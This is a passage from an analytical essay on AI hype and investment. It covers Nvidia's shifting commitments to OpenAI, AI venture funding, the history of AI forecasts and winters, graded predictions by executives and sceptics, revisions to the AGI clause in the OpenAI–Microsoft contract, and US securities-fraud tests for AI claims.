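Announcements often mix money that a company hopes to invest, has agreed to pay, and has already paid. Under the September 2025 plan, Nvidia "intends to invest up to $100 billion" in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installs each gigawatt. At the time, the companies had signed only a letter of intent, which records what they hoped to agree on, and expected to finish the details "in the coming weeks".

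In November 2025 Nvidia warned shareholders that it had "no assurance" of a definitive agreement with OpenAI, according to Wccftech's *Nvidia says there's no guarantee OpenAI will proceed*. In December its finance chief, Colette Kress, told a conference that the deal was still at the letter-of-intent stage, Fortune (2025) reported. By early 2026 the planned $100 billion investment had become a $30 billion equity stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

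Nvidia then guaranteed part of OpenAI's lease and power payments for the first 4.25 gigawatts of the Ohio campus, up to a total of $105 billion. Earlier reports had put the guarantee at $250 billion. Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults, although Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) described the guarantee as an agreement to "spend" the money. According to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, after a default SB Energy would first have to look for another tenant and then for a buyer, and OpenAI would have to repay whatever Nvidia paid out.

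| Sum | Amount | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI | Up to $100 billion | Announced in 2025, but replaced by a smaller deal |
| Nvidia's stake in OpenAI | $30 billion | Agreed in early 2026 |
| Nvidia's guarantees for the Ohio campus | Up to $105 billion | Contracted, but payable only after a default; the first takes effect in 2028 or early 2029 |
| Nvidia's further share purchases in AI and other private companies | $25 billion | Committed as of July 2026, with conditions |
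| Nvidia's orders from suppliers | $279 billion | Committed as of July 2026, though Nvidia can cancel or change some |
| Nvidia's purchases of AI companies' shares | $58.1 billion | Spent in nine months |

The investment shrank by 70%. Adding the guarantees to the stake gives $135 billion, which exceeds the original promise, but that total is misleading because the guarantees may never cost anything. A reader who adds up headline figures could also easily count the same computing capacity several times.

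Much of the spending is real, though. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* that Nvidia's share purchases grew nearly twelvefold in a year, and quotes an analyst who warns that the company is now "double exposed". If the AI boom slows, Nvidia could lose both sales and the value of its investments.

Critics call this circular, because Nvidia gives money to companies that then buy its chips. Even if every dollar of the $58.1 billion had been spent on its chips, it would account for only about a fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue, which was $164.3 billion in the first half of its fiscal year and $107.6 billion in the third quarter. Nvidia's investment might also help a company borrow from others, which would raise the share somewhat. But more than half of the data center revenue in the first half came from "hyperscale" customers, the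 companies with the largest data centers, and many of them have other profitable businesses.

Those customers have also made long commitments. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate from the rating agency Moody's that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Alphabet had agreed to $662 billion in data center leases that had not yet begun. They will owe much of that rent even if they change their minds about what AI will do.

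### AI's share of venture capital

According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, AI companies received $258.7 billion in 2025, or 61% of all venture capital worldwide. Their share in 2022 was 30%.

AI's share of venture capital roughly doubled between 2021 and 2025 because investment in other companies fell. AI companies received $257.3 billion in 2021 and almost exactly as much in 2025. Over the same period, total venture capital fell by about 47%, from more than $800 billion to $427.1 billion. Funding for companies outside AI therefore fell by more than two-thirds, from roughly $550 billion to $168 billion.

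Many investors in 2021 were betting on remote work and telemedicine during the pandemic, and those investments would have shrunk even without AI. Some of the shift in funding toward AI may also come from relabeling. The OECD identifies AI companies partly by keywords in their descriptions, so if a company that sells accounting software adds "AI" to its description, its funding can move into the AI total even though it builds the same product.

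Other counts give different shares for the same reason. AlgeriaTech's *The Numbers That Should Worry Everyone* cites an estimate from Crunchbase, which tracks start-ups, of about 50% for 2025, and reports that AI took 80% of about $297 billion in the first quarter of 2026. AI's share is clearly rising, but figures from different sources are not directly comparable.

Venture capital for AI increasingly went to computing. IT infrastructure and hosting companies received $47.4 billion in 2024 and $109.3 billion in 2025, or 42% of the 2025 total. This would be expected from van Lente's cycle once investors have accepted that AI needs more computing power. The OECD's figure of only $35.3 billion for generative AI companies in 2025 is harder to believe, because OpenAI alone announced a $40 billion funding round that year. The OECD must have left out part of the round or placed it in another category.

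The five largest AI deals in 2025 also came to nearly $63 billion, about a quarter of the money invested, while the median deal was $5 million. More than three-quarters of deals were early-stage, so a founder with an unusual idea could still raise a few million dollars. Raising the next few hundred million would be hard, and an approach that works only at a large scale might never get a fair test.

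### Has AI research narrowed?

An investor's label is weak evidence of which methods a company uses. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) looked for narrowing in the research itself. They used papers from arXiv, a website where scientists post their work before formal publication, and used software to sort the AI papers into topics by their wording.

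They then measured diversity in several ways, because a field can have many topics but nearly all its papers on one, or have its papers spread evenly over topics that are almost the same. One measure, Rao-Stirling diversity, deals with both problems. It is the average distance between the topics of two papers picked at random. For example, half the papers in a field might use neural networks to recognize images and half might use them to recognize speech. If the distance between these topics were 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the diversity would be 0.1, because two random papers would be on different topics half the time. If the second half of the papers used logical rules instead, and the distance were 0.8, the diversity would be 0.4.

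Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of AI research had stopped growing in recent years, although the number of papers was rising quickly. Research involving companies was less diverse than academic research, and more influential. Companies concentrated on deep learning, which underlies today's language models and needs a lot of data and computing power. They did less work on other methods, the social and ethical implications of AI, and applications such as health.

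Diversity can stop growing without falling, and even a neglected topic can gain researchers in an expanding field. The study's data also end before ChatGPT was released, and the study doesn't show that promises caused the pattern. Companies may have concentrated on deep learning because it worked, and other researchers may have cited their work for the same reason.

Later research explains how companies could have gained influence. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, found that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. The share of new American PhDs in AI who went to work in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to about 70% in 2020. University researchers can still invent alternatives to today's models, but few can afford to test them at a scale that would persuade anyone to switch.

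### National strategies

Governments can widen the range of approaches by funding research that companies neglect, or they can fund the approaches companies already back. In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) compared the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, recalled their countries' past achievements, warned of foreign competition and concluded that the state had to lead. They differed much more over what kind of society AI should serve.

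Bareis and Katzenbach argue that these documents help produce the futures they describe, because governments attach money to them. Once a ministry has set up institutes and hired professors to prepare for a technology it calls inevitable, a later government will find it harder to treat the technology as optional. This is a reasonable account of how lock-in could happen, but the evidence consists of policy documents, and governments don't always follow their strategies. A researcher would have to trace the budgets to find out how much each government spent, and whether it would have spent the money on something else.

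In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €20 billion fund for four AI "gigafactories", very large public-private computing centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each. By November 2026 the plan was for seven, costing about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). These are still planned sums. Von der Leyen connected the centers with technological sovereignty, but the most likely supplier of the chips is Nvidia, so a policy meant to make Europe more independent could strengthen the American company that already dominates the market. The centers could also give European researchers with unusual ideas computing power they now lack, so the rules for sharing it will matter as much as the number of centers.

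### Does accuracy matter?

If a promise can lead to 20-year leases and new power lines, checking whether it was true may come too late. Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, go further, arguing that the main problem with AI hype is how it entrenches the industry, not how accurate it is. In their view, hype concentrates money and power in a few companies, spreads AI quickly through many parts of the economy, and leaves the public with little say over where the technology goes.

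They also reject the usual remedy of teaching people more about what AI can and cannot do. Instead, they want opponents to undermine the legitimacy of AI's promoters and organize for alternatives. A year earlier, Jacobin had similarly observed that the hype kept growing even though a debunking followed every publicity stunt.

The Ohio campus illustrates the strongest part of this argument. Even if AI in 2030 falls far short of superintelligence, OpenAI will still have a lease, SB Energy will own the buildings, and the people of Pike County will live beside them. The campus would also entrench the same companies if superintelligence arrived on schedule. Someone who thinks a handful of companies should not have so much power has a reason to object either way.

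But accuracy still matters for deciding how much to object to the concentration of power. If the campus helps researchers find new medicines, as Altman predicted when OpenAI signed the lease, the public gets something in return. Accuracy also matters to the remedy that Chowdhary, Zhang and Green propose, because showing that somebody's claims were false is an obvious way to undermine their legitimacy.

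It is also hard to tell how much of the entrenchment comes from hype. A company can become dominant by selling something people want, and Nvidia sold over $100 billion worth of data center products in one quarter. Some customers bought because they believed promises about the future, and others because they already had more users than their computers could serve.

### Did the money follow promises or results?

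The obvious alternative to van Lente's account is that investors backed larger models because they performed better. Deep learning won support through its results rather than publicity. For decades most AI researchers thought neural networks had little future, and funding was scarce. Large investments came after three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest in 2012 with a network trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Their error rate was about 15%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up.

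In 2023, funding for generative AI likewise jumped after millions of people had tried ChatGPT. Investors were responding to a working product, so hype is a poor explanation for their decisions.

Other investments came before the results they were meant to fund. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 to support the development of AGI. OpenAI had released an impressive language model called GPT-2 that February, but it had not yet published its scaling laws or built GPT-3. Superintelligence also did not exist when Nvidia announced its $100 billion plan in 2025.

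A good result made a larger promise believable, the promise brought in money, and the money paid for the next result. This pattern fits van Lente's cycle, but it would also occur if investors were simply reacting sensibly to evidence. The timing of a few famous deals can't distinguish between the two explanations.

A comparison of many approaches to AI might show whether money follows results or promises. Researchers could collect dated test results, publicity and funding for each approach. If money follows results, funding should rise after an approach improves, even without publicity, and publicity without improvement should have little effect. If promises direct the money, publicity should bring in funding even when performance has not changed. The comparison would have to account for investors who correctly anticipate an improvement and invest before it happens.

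The approaches that lacked publicity are the more revealing part of the comparison, but they are harder to study. A method that nobody funded leaves few results, so it looks like one that didn't work. Hardware makes this worse. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the chips and software available at the time, and that progress on neural networks had to wait for graphics cards. Chipmakers have since redesigned those cards to run neural networks faster, so a different kind of method now has to compete on hardware built for neural networks and may do badly for that reason alone.

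Konrad's finding also suggests comparing how people respond when popular and unfashionable approaches disappoint. Developers can say that a disappointing larger model needs more data or computing power, while funders may conclude from similar results that an unfashionable method has failed. If two approaches had equally poor results and only the more famous one received more money, that would be good evidence that expectations were guiding the investment.

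An experiment would be better still, and the gigafactories' operators could run one. They could reserve a few percent of their computing power for unfashionable methods that have done well in small tests, and choose among the qualified applicants by lottery. If the chosen methods improved as quickly as mainstream models did with the same computing power, investors had probably been neglecting good ideas. If nearly all of them stalled, the case that investors had followed results would be much stronger.

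## AI predictions checked against outcomes

The history of AI allows a rough comparison of promises and results, because funders have backed the field since 1955 and the target dates of many forecasts they heard passed long ago. The outcomes show which kinds of forecast have tended to come true, and how late, but they cannot establish whether a forecast was an overpromise.

### A summer at Dartmouth

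In August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a workshop at Dartmouth College the following summer. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could solve, and improve themselves. They thought that ten carefully chosen people could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in two months (*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, 1955).

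According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, John McCarthy and his colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on artificial intelligence and got $7,500 for five weeks. Robert Morison, the foundation official who handled the request, called the grant "a modest gamble" on a field that was still hard to grasp.

The workshop gave the field its name and brought together many of its future leaders, but it did not produce the predicted advance. The most impressive program discussed there was the Logic Theorist, which could prove theorems in mathematical logic. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had developed it separately from the workshop, almost entirely with US Air Force money, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

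One technical judgment in the 1955 Dartmouth proposal turned out badly. McCarthy and colleagues wrote that the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that used computers fully, rather than the capacity of the computers themselves. The language models that eventually mastered language needed far more computing power than any 1955 computer had.

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the name "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start, chosen to tie together unrelated problems and appeal to the funder. Bender also objects that the applicants did not have to defend the "conjecture" on which their whole plan rested, that a machine can simulate every feature of intelligence. The name probably did help them get funding. But the applicants told the foundation that they were assuming the conjecture, and Morison could take this into account when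 he cut their budget.

### Four predictions for 1967

On November 14, 1957, Simon gave a speech, written with Newell, at a banquet for specialists in operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organizations. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) made four predictions for the next ten years.

| Prediction | What followed |
|---|---|
| A computer will be the world's chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
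| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 a program solved the Robbins problem, an old question in algebra; much more famous results followed in 2026 |
| A computer will write music that critics find aesthetically valuable | Hard to date, because critics disagree |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or statements about them | Did not happen, though computer models became common |

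Simon and Newell were right that computers would win at chess and prove new theorems, but chess took 40 years instead of the ten they predicted. They had some evidence, since the Logic Theorist worked and another computer played a fair game of checkers. But Simon warned the audience that such successful programs were "still very few", and a handful could not support a ten-year timetable for the world chess title. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) suggests that the most expert and imaginative people in a field may be so excited by its progress that they understate the difficulties.

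Large-scale funding began in 1962, when the US Defense Department's research agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened an office for computing. One of the office's projects, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. The office's first head thought AI would help commanders control their forces. This doesn't show that a banquet speech led to the funding, which continued after the ten years had passed. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, cites an earlier historian's view that such promises were strategic moves to establish the field.

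### Lighthill's verdict

Britain's Science Research Council had also funded AI research, and one sizable grant helped set up a department at Edinburgh University in the 1960s. By the early 1970s the council worried that the research was not delivering what researchers had promised, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician with no expertise in AI, to review the field.

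Lighthill spent about two months on the survey, which the council published with replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He found respectable but disappointing progress in automation and in computer models of the brain. He was much harsher about building robots, which was supposed to connect the two. He wrote that discoveries had not "produced the major impact that was then promised" in any part of the field.

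Lighthill blamed much of the disappointment on what he called the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten options at every step, it must consider a million sequences to look six steps ahead and a trillion to look twelve steps ahead. A computer a thousand times faster would let it look only three steps further. Programs that worked on a table of toy blocks therefore failed in the real world, unless people supplied a lot of knowledge about which options to ignore.

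British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Britain's next big AI program came after a review in 1982. In the United States, Lighthill's criticisms led the Defense Department to set up its own panel, and DARPA moved money from robotics to research with direct military uses.

The British cuts also had causes other than broken promises. Senior researchers at Edinburgh were quarreling, and a colleague later recalled that the quarrel prompted the review. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council gave the supposedly independent report some initial direction. Agar also finds that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems, so he was unlikely to think highly of work on a robot that stacked blocks.

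Lighthill made forecasts of his own, with mixed results. Correspondents had told him to expect an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines that surpassed people by 2000, and he was right to doubt both dates. He was also right that the 1970s were too early for computers to teach in ordinary language. But he wrote that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", and by the late 1990s the US Postal Service was using machines to read handwritten addresses.

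### The expert-systems boom

An expert system was a program that applied a specialist's knowledge, written as rules. To build one, engineers might interview a doctor, turn the answers into rules such as "if the patient has these symptoms, suspect this infection", and test the rules on cases. When the program made mistakes, they went back to the doctor. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University, the method's leading promoter, claimed that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional.

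The most famous success was XCON, which started with 480 rules and worked out the parts needed for each computer that the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM.

Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts commercial investment in AI at about $1 billion in 1985. Japan had started a national project to build a new generation of computers, and Feigenbaum warned that without massive public investment, Japan would overtake the United States. In 1983 DARPA announced a plan to spend $1 billion over ten years. Its goals included a self-driving vehicle for the army. Total federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

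In 1984 Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, described to a conference of AI researchers a worst case in which, within five years, the army's vehicle would fail, start-ups would close, companies would lose interest, and researchers would rename their projects to hide the connection with AI. He thought this unlikely, but much of it happened. DARPA gave up on the vehicle at the end of 1987. Makers of specialized AI computers lost their market to cheaper general-purpose machines. Senator notes that none of the four best-known expert-system companies exists today.

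The main problem was the expert systems' rules, which gave unreliable answers to cases just outside their subject. Specialists also had to update the rules whenever the subject changed, so companies that bought these programs to replace scarce experts had to hire scarce experts of another kind. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems.

The savings at DEC were a good reason to expect savings in similar work, where the products were known and the right answer was easy to check, but not to expect a program that could replace doctors or drive a truck across the country. Expert systems did survive in a more modest form. The National Research Council cites estimates from the late 1990s that more than 12,000 were in use, in a North American market of about $250 million a year. Database companies also built similar rules into their products.

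### Were there AI winters?

People in the field often describe this history as a series of summers, when promises attracted money, and winters, when disappointed funders withdrew it. They usually date the winters to the mid-1970s and the years around 1990.

Galanos objects to the winter metaphor because AI is a bundle of technologies, and work on many of them continued through both winters. Researchers stopped using the name "AI" when it put funders off. The winter of the 1970s was also largely British, and some researchers left Britain for the United States, where the field was growing. Geoffrey Hinton, who began a doctorate on neural networks at Edinburgh around the time of Lighthill's review, moved there after failing to find a job. Galanos therefore thinks that hype moves from one group of people to another instead of fading everywhere at once. The metaphor also implies that another winter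 is bound to come, which the history does not show.

American funding supports this objection for the 1970s. In 1969, during the Vietnam War and four years before Lighthill's report, Congress restricted the military to funding research with a direct military use. Researchers at the main American centers had to write more reports and show more results, but their funding did not fall much. The AI winter of the 1970s "never happened", according to an article in Communications of the ACM.

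The later slump is harder to dismiss, because companies closed and DARPA turned to other kinds of computing. By 2010, books mentioned AI less than a third as often as they had at the peak. But word counts are a poor test of Galanos's argument, since they would miss researchers who renamed their work. By contrast, the number of AI-related patents issued in the United States each year rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, though changes in the patent rules explain some of the increase. One industry and the use of the name "AI" did collapse, but much of the research continued.

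### What executives predicted

The same five executives appear in most arguments about whether today's AI promises are exaggerated. The table lists widely reported public forecasts they made from 2019 to 2025 about what AI would do, rather than what a company would earn. Each forecast had to name a period that ended by December 2026.

| Speaker and date | Claim | How to judge it | Outcome by December 2026 |
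|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2019 | Tesla would have "over a million robotaxis on the road" in 2020 | Count Teslas carrying passengers without a driver | Miss. There were none in 2020 |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years" | Look for intellectual work that the best people still do better | Miss |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or take much longer | No result would contradict it | Too hedged to judge |
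| Altman, January 2025 | In 2025 AI agents might "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | He gave no measure of "materially" | Too vague to judge |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | Meta and others would probably have, in 2025, an AI that was "a sort of midlevel engineer" | Depends on which parts of the job count | Too vague to judge, though coding agents improved quickly |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | His drug company, Isomorphic Labs, would hopefully have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year | Look for a trial | Miss. He later gave the end of 2026 as the target |
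| Amodei, March 2025 | AI would write 90% of code in three to six months | Measure the share of new code | Miss for the industry; a hit at Anthropic, by his account |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI might write essentially all code in twelve months | Measure the share of new code | Miss for the industry, though he said only that it might happen |
| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 would likely bring systems that "can figure out novel insights" | Look for important discoveries that were new to experts | Hit |

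These predictions are too few to rank the speakers, who have all made many other forecasts, and reporters prefer dramatic claims to cautious ones. The rule also leaves out promises whose deadlines have not passed. For example, if Altman's "few thousand days" until superintelligence means 3,000, the deadline is in late 2032.

Whether Amodei's forecast about code came true depends on which companies are counted. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025, and he did not limit the forecast to his own company. The industry was far from that figure in April 2025, when Google's chief executive put the share of code written with AI there at well over 30%. In October Amodei said that the forecast had come true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with. AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies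 by late 2026, so he was right about the direction, although his date was too early for everybody else.

Even if AI wrote 90% of code, engineers might have as much work as before. For example, they could keep writing 100 lines a day while AI adds 900 more. The percentage also doesn't show who decided what to build or checked that it worked.

Musk's robotaxi forecast was wrong about Tesla, but not about driverless taxis in general. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a fully driverless service to the public near Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. Tesla started carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with a few cars and a safety monitor in each. Musk had in effect promised that Tesla could do with ordinary customers' cars, across the country, what Waymo was doing with special vehicles in one area. (Buyers have sued over some of Tesla's self-driving claims.)

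Altman's prediction is the most clearly correct, because 2026 produced some of the most famous results in mathematics. In November AI systems proved that VP ≠ VNP, settling a question about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it the year's most important result in the field "for now". The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was also proved that month using AI.

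### The sceptics' record

Sceptics and professional forecasters have also often been wrong about mathematics, but they predicted too little progress. This table applies the same questions to some of their best-known claims about AI. It includes one forecast for 2029 because events have already shown it to be wrong.

| Forecaster and date | Claim | How to judge it | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
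| Forecasters recruited for a project by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, 2021 | The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, would be about 13% by June 2022 | Read the score | Far too low. It was about 50% |
| Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, May 2022 | In 2029 AI would still be unable to turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that computers can check | Give AI difficult proofs | Miss, about three years early |
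| Superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records) and AI experts, 2022 | A 2.3% and an 8.6% chance, respectively, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Mark the answers | AI reached the gold standard in July 2025 |
| Marcus, March 2024 | No GPT-5 that year, or a disappointing one, and no robust cure for invented answers | Check what OpenAI released, and test for errors | Hit |
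| Terence Tao, a mathematician, November 2024 | The problems in FrontierMath would resist AI "for several years at least" | Read the score | Miss. They lasted less than two |

FrontierMath is a benchmark of research-level math problems run by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch later added Tier 4, which was harder than the problems Tao had seen. When Tier 4 opened in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

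Marcus deserves credit for making a bold claim about proofs that was precise enough to be proven wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents working under one researcher wrote in 11 days. The next month, the company Axiom Math announced a checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's agents, directed by staff, took 24 days and found errors in the published arguments.

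A probability is harder to check than a flat claim that something won't happen. A 2.3% chance comes up about once in 43 attempts, so one surprise does not prove that the superforecasters were careless. But the forecasters in Steinhardt's project were also surprised by how fast AI improved, and so was Tao. They may have relied on past rates of progress just as progress was speeding up.

One demonstration can refute someone who says that AI cannot do a thing, but someone who says that it will can always claim that the machine is late. In 1958 a reply to Simon and Newell, published as a *Letter to the Editor*, advised forecasters to follow a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." This advice helps forecasters protect their reputations, but it is a poor guide for investors, who lose money if the machine is 30 years late.

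In 2026 Bender made another claim with a similar weakness, writing that the technologies people call AI, including programs for translation, chess and protein structure, are all separate systems built for one purpose each. That is still a fair description of specialized protein software. But a single language model can now translate, write programs, describe pictures and prove theorems, so critics can no longer treat AI's generality as an illusion created by the name "AI".

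### Test scores and economic effects

Executives may have been too optimistic about when AI would change the world, and sceptics too pessimistic about how it would perform on tests, partly because they are often talking about different things. Problems in the FrontierMath benchmark have definite answers that a computer can check, but a company that wants to use AI has to decide what counts as a good result, connect the system to its records, and work out who is responsible for mistakes.

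Reliability also matters more at work. A system that completes each step correctly 98% of the time will finish a 20-step task without an error only about two-thirds of the time. That can be enough for a mathematician, who needs one correct proof and can discard the failures, but not for a bank making payments.

In 2016, Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and that hospitals should stop training them. AI did learn to find many diseases in scans, but the magazine Works in Progress reported that American hospitals were offering a record number of radiology training places in 2025. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients, advise other doctors and choose which scans to do. Senator makes the same point about the expert systems of the 1980s, which did little for doctors' productivity because diagnosis was a small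 part of their job.

People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In early 2025 METR, a research group that evaluates AI, asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. The result applies to early 2025 models and to experts on familiar projects. When METR tried again with newer tools, it found signs that AI was saving time, but many programmers no longer wanted to work without it, which made the comparison unreliable.

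Business surveys are less reliable than this experiment. Senator reports that 78% of organizations used AI for at least one function, and cites MIT researchers' finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The two figures are compatible, since an organization can use a chatbot every day without measurably affecting its profits. But a pilot can be useful before it affects profits, so the 95% figure probably overstates the failure rate.

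The largest economic forecasts cannot be checked yet. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, or by 2030 at the latest. In 2023 the bank Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise the world's annual output by 7% over ten years. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by no more than about 0.7% over a decade. Both estimates relied on assumptions about how many tasks AI would take over and how much money that would save. Proofs of famous theorems by AI do not show which estimate is right, because few businesses need such proofs, but they weaken any low estimate based on the assumption that AI will stay as limited as it was in 2024.

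### Repair work

When a forecast starts to fail, its author can admit the mistake or change the promise so that people keep believing in it. The simplest change is a new date. In 2024, Musk predicted that the promised machine would arrive in 2025 or 2026. In early 2026, he told Fink it would arrive in 2026 or 2027, which was still about a year away.

When an AI system falls short of a claim, people can change the claim's wording. Tesla sold software called "Full Self-Driving" for years before adding "(Supervised)" to the name in 2024. Some users of expert systems began calling them "knowledge-based systems", which described how the programs worked and dropped the claim that they performed like experts. That name was more honest than the old one, so changing the wording isn't always an attempt to mislead.

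When DARPA's AI program disappointed in the late 1980s, its leaders changed the goal and redirected computing research toward problems such as weather prediction. Funders can also present their own history more favorably. DARPA's cuts feature in most accounts of the AI winters, but Galanos points out that the agency announced a new AI campaign in 2018 by describing five decades of work on the technology.

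Changing a forecast is reasonable when the evidence changes, but a speaker who never mentions the old date makes it harder for listeners to notice that it has passed. Hassabis used to give 2030 as the year when AGI would begin to arrive, and in October 2026 he was reported to expect it within two to three years. He acknowledged the change, saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer", according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). The roboticist Rodney Brooks goes further. He published dated predictions in January 2018 and has graded them in public every year since.

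Changes to the definition of AGI are easiest to trace when money depends on them, as it did in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. OpenAI had defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft began investing in 2019 and received a license to OpenAI's technology that excluded AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI.

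| Date | How the companies would decide that AGI had arrived | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's board would decide, using the company's definition | Microsoft's license, which excluded AGI |
| 2023, as reported in December 2024 | The system would have to be capable of earning about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft's license |
| October 2025 | Independent experts would have to confirm OpenAI's announcement | How long OpenAI shared its revenue with Microsoft, and some rights to its research |
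| April 2026 | No longer relevant to the payments | OpenAI would share revenue until 2030, whatever its technical progress |

The original clause gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it. The profit test set a numerical threshold, but it measured profit rather than capability. A system whose great discoveries were given away would fail the test, and a very popular shopping assistant might pass. The panel of experts took the final decision away from OpenAI, though the public announcement did not explain how the experts would judge. The October revision also let Microsoft use OpenAI's models until 2032, including any built after AGI, which made the decision about AGI much less important.

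OpenAI and Microsoft may have made these changes for an innocent reason, since neither could plan properly while the end of a license worth billions of dollars might depend on the disputed term "AGI". But the term had also helped OpenAI raise money and recruit researchers. In August 2025 Altman told the broadcaster CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". Eight months later, the companies stopped using it to decide how long OpenAI would pay Microsoft.

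## When a promise about AI becomes fraud

An executive who misses a forecast, or quietly moves its date, usually hasn't broken the law. US securities law punishes people who mislead investors about something important. Its main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers a founder pitching to venture capitalists as well as a listed company addressing its shareholders. Investors who sue under this rule must show that the speaker knew a statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. Many overpromises are legal because a claim can go beyond its evidence without meeting that standard.

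Judges have several tests for telling fraud from optimism. Suppose an AI company tells investors one of these things:

- "AI will transform medicine."
- "We expect our system to automate 80% of orders by 2027."
- "Our system automates 80% of orders."

### Fact, opinion and puffery

The claim that the system automates 80% of orders today is a statement of fact, because anyone with the company's records could count the orders. The forecast for 2027 and the remark about medicine are opinions about the future.

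In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court described three ways an opinion can still mislead investors: the speaker may not hold it, it may include a false statement of fact, or the speaker may omit facts about its basis that conflict with what investors would assume. Suppose the company's engineers have told its executives that the system will never automate more than 40% of orders. If the executives tell investors that they expect 80% and don't mention the engineers' view, they may be liable even though they stated only an expectation.

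A false statement must also be material, which means that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, as Nisli explains in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal. An automation rate easily meets this standard because it affects labor costs. If a company automates 80% of a million orders, people must handle the other 200,000. If the true rate is 5%, they must handle 950,000, and the labor costs almost five times as much.

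In 1988, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the probability of an uncertain event against the size of its effect. By that reasoning, even a small chance of AGI could be material, because the effect would be so large.

Puffery is praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it, and judges treat it as immaterial. "AI will transform medicine" is an example, because it gives no product, date or amount that an investor could use to value a company.

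The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton wrote in May 2026 that a company can defend calling a product "intelligent" when it uses only basic automation. Advertising a "proprietary machine learning model" when people do the work would be fraud. Most cases fall between these extremes and are harder to classify, such as when a company calls its model proprietary but built most of it on another company's.

### The safe harbor for forecasts

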